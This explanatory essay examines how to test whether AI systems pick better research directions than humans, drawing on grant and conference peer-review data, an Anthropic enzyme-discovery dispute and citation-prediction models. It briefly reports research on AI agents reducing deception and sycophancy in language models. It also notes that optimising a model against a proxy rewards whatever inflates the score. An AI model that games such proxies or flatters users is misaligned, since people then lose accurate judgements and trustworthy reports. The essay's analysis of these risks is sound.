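# How to test whether an AI system chooses better research directions than humans

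## What research taste is and why it is hard to check

Research taste is the judgement that researchers use to decide which problems to work on, which experiments to run and how to read the results. It seems to come mostly from experience, though talent probably plays some part, and scientists in many fields sometimes speak of it as inborn. People who have watched many projects succeed and fail start to recognise which questions will lead to further discoveries and which anomalies are bugs in the code, often before they can explain why. They also draw on knowledge of the field, including what other groups have tried, how far each technique can be trusted and what a given result would make possible elsewhere. Much of taste is specific to one subject, so an expert in bacterial genetics who moves to machine learning has to acquire a good part of it again.

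Research taste has two parts. Problem selection is the choice of which question or direction to pursue. Experimental taste is the judgement used to design experiments and interpret their results once the problem is chosen. A research direction here means a line of work that would take months or years, such as a search for new gene-editing enzymes in viruses, rather than a single experiment within it.

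Researchers usually find out within hours or days that an experiment was poorly designed, but they may need months or years to notice that they picked a poor problem. By then they will have several other explanations, such as bad equipment, a student leaving or a rival group getting there first. They also run many experiments in a career but choose few problems, so they learn problem selection from a small and noisy set of examples. A good mentor speeds up the process, because a student can guess the mentor's advice, hear the real advice the same afternoon and learn from the difference. But the mentor also learned from few examples. Researchers tend to become confident in their choices well before they become accurate, so their confidence is a weak guide to whether a direction is good.

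An AI system might in principle do better than a person. Many copies of one system can pool what they observe, and could follow the outcomes of far more projects than any person sees in a lifetime. But language models learn from the written record, which omits much of what experts know, and the published part of that record overrepresents projects that worked.

The question matters in practice because forecasts of AI progress treat research taste as a multiplier on experimental compute, the computing power a laboratory has for experiments. AI laboratories have handed much of their coding and experimental work to AI systems, but say that people still set the research priorities. Whether they should hand over that job too depends on how AI systems' choices compare with people's, which is hard to test.

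### The claim

The claim to test is that an AI system chooses research directions with higher expected value than those human researchers choose, given equal execution and resources. In symbols, let V(d, c) be the value that direction d yields under conditions c, which include the team, money, equipment and time. The claim is that, for the same c, the average of V(d, c) is higher over the AI system's choices than over the human researchers' choices.

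"Expected value" means an average over luck, so one success or failure, however large, cannot settle the claim. "Value" has no agreed unit. It might mean practical use or the amount of later work that a result makes possible, and whoever designs a test has to choose a definition. "Human researchers" is also vague, because an AI system could choose better than the average doctoral student but worse than the dozen people whose decisions steer a field. The second comparison matters more for a laboratory, since a few senior people set directions for everyone else.

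Such comparisons are already practical for some kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks measure these faults, and an agent could test an idea by training a model for about half an hour on one processor. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods, and starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

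That result is evidence about AI judgement, but mostly about experimental taste, because people had picked the ten faults and the benchmarks before any agent started. The comparison was also between the best methods from an automated search and what people could devise in a working day, so some of the advantage may come from the number of attempts. It was possible only because each method could be scored within an hour, and a research direction that takes years can't be scored that quickly.

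### Four obstacles to a direct test

The most obvious obstacle to checking research taste is that the value of a direction can take decades to become clear. In 1987, researchers in Japan described odd repeats in the DNA of a bacterium. The repeats, now called CRISPR, turned out to be part of a bacterial defence system, which became the basis for a method of gene editing in 2012. Anyone grading the direction in 1995 would have seen a minor curiosity. Other directions take even longer to judge. Biologists found vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures, in rat cells in 1986, and forty years later nobody can say whether studying them was a good choice. A single human cell can hold thousands of vaults. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), a Hungarian news report, biologists have proposed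 many functions for them and confirmed none, and experiments on mice suggest that an animal can live without them.

Delay is a bigger problem when testing AI systems because laboratories replace their models every few months. A result that took ten years would apply to a system that had been out of use for most of that time.

Confounding occurs when a direction's outcome reflects other causes, such as skill, funding, fame or luck, as well as its merit. A rich and able team can produce more from a mediocre direction than a poor team can from an excellent one. Other groups also follow famous laboratories into a subject, and their work makes the subject look more important. A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to separate these causes, even when the case is recent and most of the people involved are willing to talk.

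#### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the first result of its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits its Claude model with finding the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene occurs in jumbo phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and lies beside an array of repeated sequences resembling those of CRISPR. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, but said Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the larger system, including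 the array and an additional protein of unknown function.

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* gives the company's account of the search. Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases in a very large database of DNA sequences. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours on the task and picked out 3,500 candidates, of which the 20 most compelling were kept. One agent found the repeats, analysed them and filed a report for human review. Anthropic's scientists then investigated the finding in the laboratory.

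Within days of Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, sets out his case. Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he briefly consulted for filed a patent covering them in 2023, with Mestre as a co-inventor. His group had not published its work, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and in doing so Mestre had given the model drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. The group had recognised the associated RNA array more than a year before the announcement. It had also analysed the same dataset, from a 2022 experiment on infected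 microbes, that Claude's agents later retrieved.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not claim to have proof otherwise. In comments carried by Scripps News, he said that information about his work might somehow have reached the model in training, or that the search might have relied on far more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's wording suggested. He thought the second more plausible. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, lent support to that view by noting that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing.

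So the finding has at least five possible causes: the model's judgment of what was interesting, the biologists' decision to look at reverse transcriptases, their expertise in framing the task and reading the results, the volume of the search, and Mestre's unpublished work. Anthropic's denial counts against the last, and nothing on the public record contradicts it. The other four have not been separated. According to The Irish Times, the company's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from but did not describe their precise prompts, so an outsider cannot tell how much the instructions narrowed the field. Full logs would help separate these causes, as would a second search by human experts with comparable computing power and the same starting examples.

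Even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate, the case is poor evidence that Claude chooses problems better than humans do. Humans chose the family of enzymes, and within it Claude picked out something that a human group had already judged worth years of work. This suggests that Claude's judgement was as good as an expert's on one occasion. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought that was a real change, because the system received a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting. But nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, so the value of the direction is still unknown.

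Anthropic's next biological result had the same problem. Its researchers used Claude to search a database of 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found them in bacteria, in archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and in phages. Anthropic says seven of the candidates assembled into vault-like particles in the laboratory. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, called the work exciting but, Qubit reports, found it hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous financial resources. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, considered the experiments the real advance, because earlier research had already hinted at vault proteins in bacteria and phages.

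#### Roads not taken

A missing counterfactual is the unknown outcome of a direction that nobody pursued. If an AI system recommends direction A, a human team prefers B and the laboratory funds A, a good result from A doesn't show that the AI system chose better, since B might have produced a better one. The enzyme search narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20. Some of the other 3,480 may have been more important than the ARTs, but no one can know without follow-up work.

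An AI system can only choose better research directions than people if it sometimes chooses differently from them. But the historical record consists almost entirely of directions that people chose, so the outcome is usually missing when the system disagrees with them. A test needs those missing outcomes, because the cases where the system and the humans agree can't show which of them chooses better, even though their outcomes are known.

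The last obstacle is that a few large successes can account for most of the value in a field. Suppose that one direction in fifty is worth 100 units and the rest are worth 1 unit each. A chooser who finds valuable directions at that rate averages about 3 units per direction, and one who finds them twice as often averages about 5. If each pursues ten directions, there is a 54 per cent chance that neither finds a valuable one, which leaves their records identical, and about a 13 per cent chance that the worse chooser comes out ahead. Even an expensive experiment with ten multi-year directions on each side would therefore fail to identify the better chooser most of the time.

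Dropping the outliers would make the results less variable but the comparison worse, because the purpose of good problem selection is to produce them. A chooser who avoids failures by picking safe topics can have a higher median result but a lower average than one who takes more risks.

### Proxies and their validity

The eventual value of a research direction takes too long to observe, so every practical test relies on a proxy, which is something that can be measured sooner and stands in for that value. Examples include citations over the first few years, expert ratings of a proposal, and the result of a small trial experiment. A proxy's validity is how closely it tracks eventual value. Researchers often express validity as a correlation r, which is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive linear relation.

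Even a weak proxy is useful. Take 100 candidate directions and a proxy with r = 0.3, and suppose that proxy scores and true values both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Measure each in standard deviations from its own average. A direction with proxy score p then has an average true value of r × p. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the direction with the best proxy score has an expected true value of

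0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above average.

A direction at that level is better than roughly 77 per cent of the candidates. A perfect proxy would have gained the full 2.5. Results also vary widely around the average, so the top-scoring direction still has a little over a one-in-five chance of being worse than the average candidate.

The same arithmetic applies to a chooser's judgement, because a ranking by an expert or an AI system is also a proxy with some validity. If both rank the same list, the one with the higher validity picks the better direction on average. But a chooser with lower validity can make up for it by considering more options. The best of 10,000 normal draws lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so an AI system with a validity of 0.2 that considers 10,000 options gains 0.77 standard deviations, slightly more than an expert with a validity of 0.3 who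 considers 100. The system's choices would be as good as the expert's, although its judgement of any single option would be clearly worse. This effect may explain much of what a search by 950 agents finds. Whether it should count as taste depends on the purpose. A laboratory that only wants good directions need not care, provided that generating and screening the extra options takes few resources.

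All of this assumes that the link between proxy and value holds at the extremes, and heavy optimisation can break that link. Proxy scores contain error, and picking the highest score favours options whose scores are inflated by error. If value and error are both normally distributed, the damage is limited. With a correlation of 0.3 between proxy and value, going from 100 options to 10,000 raises the winner's expected true value from 0.75 to about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected proxy score rises from 2.5 to 3.85, so the score overstates its value by a wider margin.

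The result is quite different when the proxy occasionally makes large errors. Suppose one option in a thousand has a feature that adds 10 standard deviations to its proxy score and nothing to its value, such as a fashionable phrase that reviewers overrate. The overall correlation hardly changes, falling from 0.30 to about 0.29. Among 100 options, the chance that any has this feature is less than one in ten, and the expected gain drops only to 0.68. Among 10,000 options, about ten will have it, one of them will almost certainly win, and the expected gain falls to about 0.45. Searching a hundred times as many options therefore produces a worse choice on average. The correlation doesn't reveal this problem because it mostly reflects ordinary options, while a large search tends to select the rare ones with large errors.

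Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people make it a target. Training an AI system to score well on a proxy makes the proxy a target in a strong sense, because the training rewards whatever raises the score. Chen and colleagues faced this problem because their agents worked to improve particular benchmark scores. They therefore tested the resulting methods on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements carried over. Such checks need a second measure that was not used in the optimisation and is closer to the real goal. For a research direction, the natural second measure is what happens over the following years, so the check again takes years.

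Comparing AI and human choices adds another difficulty, because a proxy may relate to true value differently for the two groups. If the AI system's directions score one standard deviation higher than the human ones on a proxy with r = 0.3, the expected difference in true value is 0.3 standard deviations only if that relationship is the same for both. Researchers can estimate r only from directions that somebody has already pursued, and people chose nearly all of those. Expert ratings might track value among human proposals partly because a clear and well-informed proposal tends to come from a competent scientist, but a language model can write such a proposal for a poor idea as easily as for a good one.

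## How well human reviewers predict which research will matter

For decades, funders and conferences have used peer review, in which researchers rate proposals or papers by others in their field. Their records show how those ratings compare with what happened afterwards, which gives a rough idea of the human performance an AI system would have to beat. Grant review is closest to choosing a research direction, because reviewers see only a plan. Conference and journal reviewers see finished work, so they can judge the results as well as the idea. Most studies of these ratings count later citations, which are a flawed measure of value but exist for almost every paper.

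### Grant scores and later results

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, committees of scientists score grant applications. The NIH converts each score into a percentile rank among the applications that the same committee reviewed that year, with 0 as the best, and funds applications roughly in order of rank. In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed 137,215 research project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that resulted.

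Li and Agha found that, among grants from the same committee and year, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 19.6 per cent fewer citations. Some of that gap could reflect reputation, since reviewers know who the applicants are and established scientists attract citations anyway. Two of the five official criteria also concern the investigator and the environment rather than the idea. After controlling for each applicant's earlier papers and citations, degrees, experience, previous grants, institution, gender and ethnicity, Li and Agha found that the worse score was associated with 14.8 per cent fewer citations, 7.3 per cent fewer papers, 14 per cent fewer patents, and 22 per cent fewer papers among the most cited 0.1 per cent of their year.

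So the reviewers seem to have noticed something in the proposals that a CV would not reveal. It is unclear how much of that was the choice of problem, because a good proposal also has sound methods. Better-scored applications also tend to receive larger budgets, which pay for more papers.

A year later, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) re-analysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It included only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything below that. Among these grants, the percentile explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was paired with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.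 Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, 17 per cent produced no citations at all. Only grants at 2 or better drew significantly more citations than those below them, and the paper suggested that the NIH might as well choose among the top fifth by lottery.

Both results can hold because Li and Agha compared averages, while Fang and colleagues tested how well a score sorts individual grants. In the full sample, a grant drew 291 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 574. In the re-analysis, each percentile point worse in score went with about 9.6 fewer citations, so two groups of grants ten points apart would differ by about 96 citations on average. That is a large difference for a funder awarding thousands of grants, but it is only a sixth of the standard deviation, so a ten-point gap is very weak evidence of which of two particular grants will do better. Some of the 96-citation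 difference may also be an artefact, because Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of award, and newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

In both analyses, the scores are also most informative at the very top. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 paper that considers them together, suggests that reviewers may be able to recognise the best 2 per cent. It also suggests that famous applicants may get both the best scores and the most citations because they are famous. Li and Agha's controls make this second explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

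### What happens when only the winners are observed

Neither analysis includes applications that the NIH turned down. Li and Agha reasonably left them out because a lack of money reduces what an applicant can produce, however good the idea. But this makes the reviewers look worse at predicting than they are, because the funded applications all have similar scores.

Suppose that scores correlate at 0.3 with eventual value across all applications, and that both follow the normal distribution. If the funder takes the top fifth, scores within that group have a standard deviation of only 0.47, so they predict a spread in value of 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.14. The spread that scores do not predict is as large as before, at about 0.95. The correlation among funded grants is therefore

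0.14 / √(0.14² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.15,

which is half the original figure. The table gives the same calculation for other cut-offs.

| Applications funded | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation with value | Variation in value explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.30 | 9.0% |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.19 | 3.5% |
| Top fifth | 0.47 | 0.15 | 2.1% |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.13 | 1.6% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range, and it also affects measures of agreement between reviewers. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several earlier studies with very low agreement covered only a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18 per cent, and that agreement was better over the full range.

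The correlation between percentile scores and citations was about 0.09 in Fang and colleagues' sample, which would correspond to about 0.19 across all applications. This estimate is rough because neither percentiles nor citations are normally distributed, and nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

Grants funded despite poor scores make the problem worse. About 1 per cent of the grants in Li and Agha's sample had percentiles above 50, and these did better than their scores implied, presumably because NIH staff had seen merit that the committee missed. A poorly scored project that gets funded usually has something else in its favour, which flattens the relation between score and outcome among funded projects.

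In a test of AI judgement, the system and the human experts therefore have to rate the same candidates. If the system achieves a correlation of 0.3 on a mix of good and bad ideas, while the human figure of 0.15 comes from funded grants, the system will look twice as good even though there may be no difference. The narrower range of quality among funded grants is probably more relevant to a laboratory, which rarely needs help rejecting hopeless ideas but has to choose among several good ones.

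### How often two committees agree

Reviewers who disagree about a paper cannot all be right, so their level of agreement limits how accurate they can be. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the experiment was repeated in 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35 per cent.

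The disagreement looks worse among accepted papers. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 77 per cent if decisions had been random at the 2021 acceptance rate. Agreement was lowest on the papers that the committees liked most. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Authors are no more consistent. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a companion survey in which co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time.

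Agreement between review committees seems to have changed little in recent years. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses public review scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate a second committee for every paper with a final decision between 2017 and 2025. The simulated committees disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. The method probably understates disagreement, since with four reviewers per paper it gives 21.9 per cent for a case in which the 2021 experiment found 26.6 per cent.

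Grant reviewers are similarly noisy. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The averages for the four funders were between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers usually call good. Stable habits of individual reviewers, such as harshness, accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Most of that variation was specific to the application or unexplained, so replacing the harsh reviewers would not help much.

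### Review scores and the later fate of papers

Consistent reviewers can still be wrong, so their scores also have to be compared with later results. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS 2014 programme, made this comparison for that conference in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), using citations seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they traced, most of which had appeared elsewhere, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones.

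Restriction of range explains part of this contrast. Under the same normal model, a correlation of 0.22 among the lower-scored three-quarters of papers implies about 0.29 overall and about 0.15 in the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below that, so the reviewers probably were worse at predicting among the top-scored papers, but by less than the raw correlations suggest. The NIH data show the opposite pattern, with the clearest signal among the best scores, and nobody has a convincing explanation for the difference.

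Two other questions on the NeurIPS review form predicted citations better than the overall score did. Among accepted papers, citations correlated at 0.16 with reviewers' guesses about whether a paper could have a major impact, and at 0.25 with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects clear writing, which also attracts citations. If so, an AI system could predict citations fairly well by rewarding clear prose, even if it couldn't tell which problems matter.

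*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) likewise found only a weak link between reviewers' scores and citation rates among papers accepted at machine-learning conferences. It notes that differences in popularity between subfields may obscure the link.

Authors may predict the impact of their own papers better than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked people who had submitted several papers to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2023 to rank them before any reviews came in. Over the following 16 months, authors' top-ranked papers received about twice as many citations as their bottom-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the first choice of at least one author. Comparing papers by the same person removes much of the confounding by fame and skill, but authors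 may also promote their favorite papers more.

Su and colleagues also report that self-rankings predicted citations better than review scores did. Among accepted papers, the high group averaged 13.5 more citations than the low group when papers were grouped by self-ranking, and 7.9 more when they were grouped by final review score. But one paper had 979 citations, and its authors ranked it first while the reviewers scored it below their other submissions. Averaged over the 280 authors in the comparison, it adds about 3.5 citations to whichever group contains it. Without it, the gaps would be roughly 10 for self-rankings and 11 for review scores, so self-rankings would no longer predict better. The evidence from rejected papers is stronger. They don't include the 979-citation paper, and the gap was 6.1 citations for self-rankings and 0.8 for review scores.

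### Papers that leading journals rejected

Rejected papers are often published elsewhere, so researchers can see how the work that gatekeepers passed over later fared. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, including The BMJ. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals accepted 62, and 757 of the rest were later published elsewhere. The accepted papers were cited more on average than the rejected ones. Among the rejected papers, those that editors had sent to reviewers were cited more than those rejected without review. Siler and colleagues concluded that editors and reviewers had generally made good decisions. However, the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without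 sending them to reviewers.

The rejection of all 14 of the most cited papers is weak evidence that editors can't recognise the most successful papers, and no evidence that they avoid them. Rejected papers made up 92 per cent of those eventually published, so if editors had no ability to recognise the most cited papers, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all 14 were rejected. The higher average citation count of accepted papers is also hard to interpret, because publication in a leading journal itself brings readers and citations.

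Comparing rejected papers only with each other avoids that difficulty, since none of them had the benefit of the journal's name. Card and DellaVigna did this for economics journals, in a study Clancy describes in *What does peer review know?*. Among the papers the journals rejected, those with better reviews went on to receive more citations. Together with the evidence from NeurIPS rejects, this is good evidence that reviewers have a modest ability to predict citations.

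### The level an AI system has to beat

How well humans predict which research will matter depends on how many reviewers contribute to the judgement, so there is no single human level. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a Norwegian funder where the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.29. Suppose such a reviewer's scores correlate at 0.20 with the eventual value of the research. If reviewers' individual errors are independent, averaging three reviewers' scores raises the correlation to 0.28, and averaging ten raises it to 0.33. Adding more reviewers cannot raise it above 0.37, because averaging does not remove the errors that all reviewers share.

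An AI system could beat a typical reviewer without understanding research any better than reviewers do, just by reproducing the average opinion of a large group and applying it consistently. That would be useful to a funder, but it isn't what people usually mean by superhuman taste. A fair test of superhuman taste would compare the system with the pooled judgement of a good panel.

When human reviewers predict poorly, it is also harder to detect an improvement on them. Suppose that human judgement correlates at 0.2 with eventual value, the AI system's correlates at 0.3, and their errors are unrelated. The AI system's top choice would then be expected to beat the average candidate by a margin 50 per cent larger than the human's, which is a worthwhile gain. But a test would need about 1,300 directions with known outcomes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual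 5 per cent significance level. If the two correlations were 0.6 and 0.7, about 420 would be enough.

In practice, outcomes are also noisy. If the test uses a measure that correlates at 0.5 with eventual value, the two correlations shrink to 0.10 and 0.15, and the number of directions needed rises to about 5,800. Funders and conferences have records on that scale, but almost all concern work that people proposed. No laboratory could start thousands of new multi-year projects to compare its own choices with an AI system's.

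## Citations as the measure: models trained to predict impact

Citation counts exist for millions of papers, enough to both train and test a model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, first released March 2026, since revised) uses them for both. It defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and it measures impact by a paper's expected citations over all future years. One of its two models, Scientific Judge, predicts which of two papers has more citations. The other, Scientific Thinker, proposes new ideas and learns from Judge's assessments of them.

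### Learning from pairs of papers

A paper's citation count depends heavily on its field and age, so Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They started from 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint site arXiv up to the end of 2024. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own total. A paper with 40 citations could therefore be paired with one that had 25, but not with one that had 30. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

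For each pair, Judge sees the titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. It is trained by reinforcement learning. Judge makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether or not the reasoning is sensible. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The gap within each pair was wider, at least 32 citations and 50 per cent. Judge compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and had to be right both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and always picking the first paper would score zero. The best version of Judge, built on an open model with 30 billion parameters, scored as follows.

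| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 (904 pairs) | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Papers posted after the base model's release (194 pairs) | 69.6 | 81.4 |
| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Other fields, after training only on computer science | 63.9 | 71.2 |
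| Biology preprints (160 pairs) | 65.0 | 70.6 |

GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6 per cent on the main test. The difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be chance. However, GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage, because its training data could have included later discussion of papers from 2024 or earlier.

The most convincing test uses papers posted after the base model's release, since the base model can't have been trained on them. But it measures very early attention, because Tong and colleagues took the citation counts in July 2026, when those papers were about seven to eleven months old. The training labels also seem to include citations made during 2025, so Judge could have learned which topics were popular that year.

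The results for unseen fields are more mixed. Training on computer science alone helped in every other field, but in biology the gain was nine more correct pairs out of 160, which may be luck. With another base model, Qwen2.5-32B, training on computer science alone worked as well as training on all fields. This suggests that the training partly brings out knowledge the base model already has, or simply teaches it to pick the same paper regardless of the order in which the two are shown.

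Fame could also explain some of Judge's success. Judge isn't given authors' names, but an abstract may reveal a famous group through its subject or the scale of its experiments. Tong and colleagues therefore tested the models on 541 pairs of papers that shared an author, a computer-science academic, and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. They also used 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts were closely similar in meaning, as measured by a model. On these tests, training raised the accuracy of two base models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, compared with 13 to 19 points on the main test. So part of the original gain may have come from cues about authors and topics, but much of it did not.

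These controls don't account for differences in execution. Two papers by the same professor may have had very different budgets and students. Abstracts also usually report results. If an abstract mentions that a method halved the error rate, Judge's input includes evidence that the project worked, which somebody choosing a direction would not have. Judge's accuracy therefore reflects both how good the problem was and how well the work turned out.

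Judge's 83 per cent also depends on how far apart the papers in each pair are in citations. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with the logarithm of citations, and both are normally distributed, the judge will pick the more-cited paper 58 per cent of the time when the papers' log citations differ by half a standard deviation, 66 per cent when they differ by one, and 79 per cent when they differ by two. Judge's result therefore can't be fairly compared with the 54 per cent that NIH percentile scores achieved on pairs of grants, because many of those pairs were close and the NIH reviewers saw only plans. No human researchers took Judge's test, so it can't show whether Judge is better than they are.

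### Predicting from the idea alone

An earlier and much smaller project, *TastyBench*, asked models to judge papers without seeing their results. It collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and narrowed them to 38 that proposed improved algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. It ranked the 38 by citation velocity, the average number of citations per month over the first 15 months. A language model then reduced each abstract to a paragraph describing only the approach. Other models compared these paragraphs in pairs, and *TastyBench* turned each model's choices into a ranking. A model's taste score was the correlation between its ranking and the ranking by citation velocity.

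Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did poorly. Telling them that citation velocity was the goal made no difference, and longer technical summaries, which were possible for 25 of the papers, did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. The researchers took that score as a rough lower bound for superhuman ability and concluded that the models did not have superhuman research taste.

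*TastyBench* also acknowledges that citation velocity may reflect a team's computing power or prestige, that every paper in the set was good enough to be published, and that no humans had tried the task. The missing human scores undermine the conclusion most, because a model could score far below 0.525 and still beat the NeurIPS reviewers of 2014, whose scores predicted citations only weakly. With 38 papers, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.3 either way, so *TastyBench* could easily have missed a useful level of skill.

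In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also removed the results, but trained a model on far more papers, about 100,000 in computer science from 2010 to 2024. They had a language model split each paper into a research goal and a description of the idea, leaving out findings and claims of superiority. They then sorted the papers into five classes by average citations per year since publication, from less than about one citation every three years to 40 or more a year. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict a paper's class from its goal and idea.

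The model predicted the right class for 48.0 per cent of held-out papers, against 27.7 per cent for GPT-5 without training and about 20 per cent for guessing. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true classes, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5. These figures are high but involve a good deal of hindsight. The held-out papers come from the same years as the training papers, so the model could learn from 2020 papers which topics had become popular and then rate a 2016 paper on one of them highly. This is leakage, meaning that a system supposed to judge from an earlier date has information about later events. A fairer test would train the model only on papers and citations up to some year and then have it predict the impact of later papers.

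Kale and colleagues also tried simpler models. A standard statistical classifier that used only the words in the research goal was right 34.5 per cent of the time, and adding the idea raised this only to 36.2 per cent. Much of what words can predict therefore comes from the topic. Although the goal is what a researcher selects, this result doesn't show that citations can test problem selection, because the citation classes adjust for a paper's age but not for its subfield. A goal in a large subfield will attract more citations because more people are there to cite it.

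Differences between topics may also explain why these models did well and those in *TastyBench* did badly. The *TastyBench* papers all belonged to one narrow subject, so the popularity of a topic could not help much in predicting impact. Training is another possible reason. Nobody has yet tested a trained model on ideas without results, using closely matched topics and only papers that appeared after its training ended.

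### Ideas that nobody has cited

Predictions about the impact of existing papers are easier to check than proposals for new ones. Scientific Thinker receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. During training, it writes eight follow-ups for each paper, and a small version of Judge compares all 28 pairs. Each follow-up's reward is the share of the other seven it beats.

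To test Thinker, Tong and colleagues had three general-purpose models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, vote on which of two ideas would get more citations. Ideas from the larger version of Thinker beat those from its untrained base model 81.5 per cent of the time, and 83.0 per cent of the time when the starting papers came from later months. They also won 54.2 per cent of comparisons with ideas from the three voting models.

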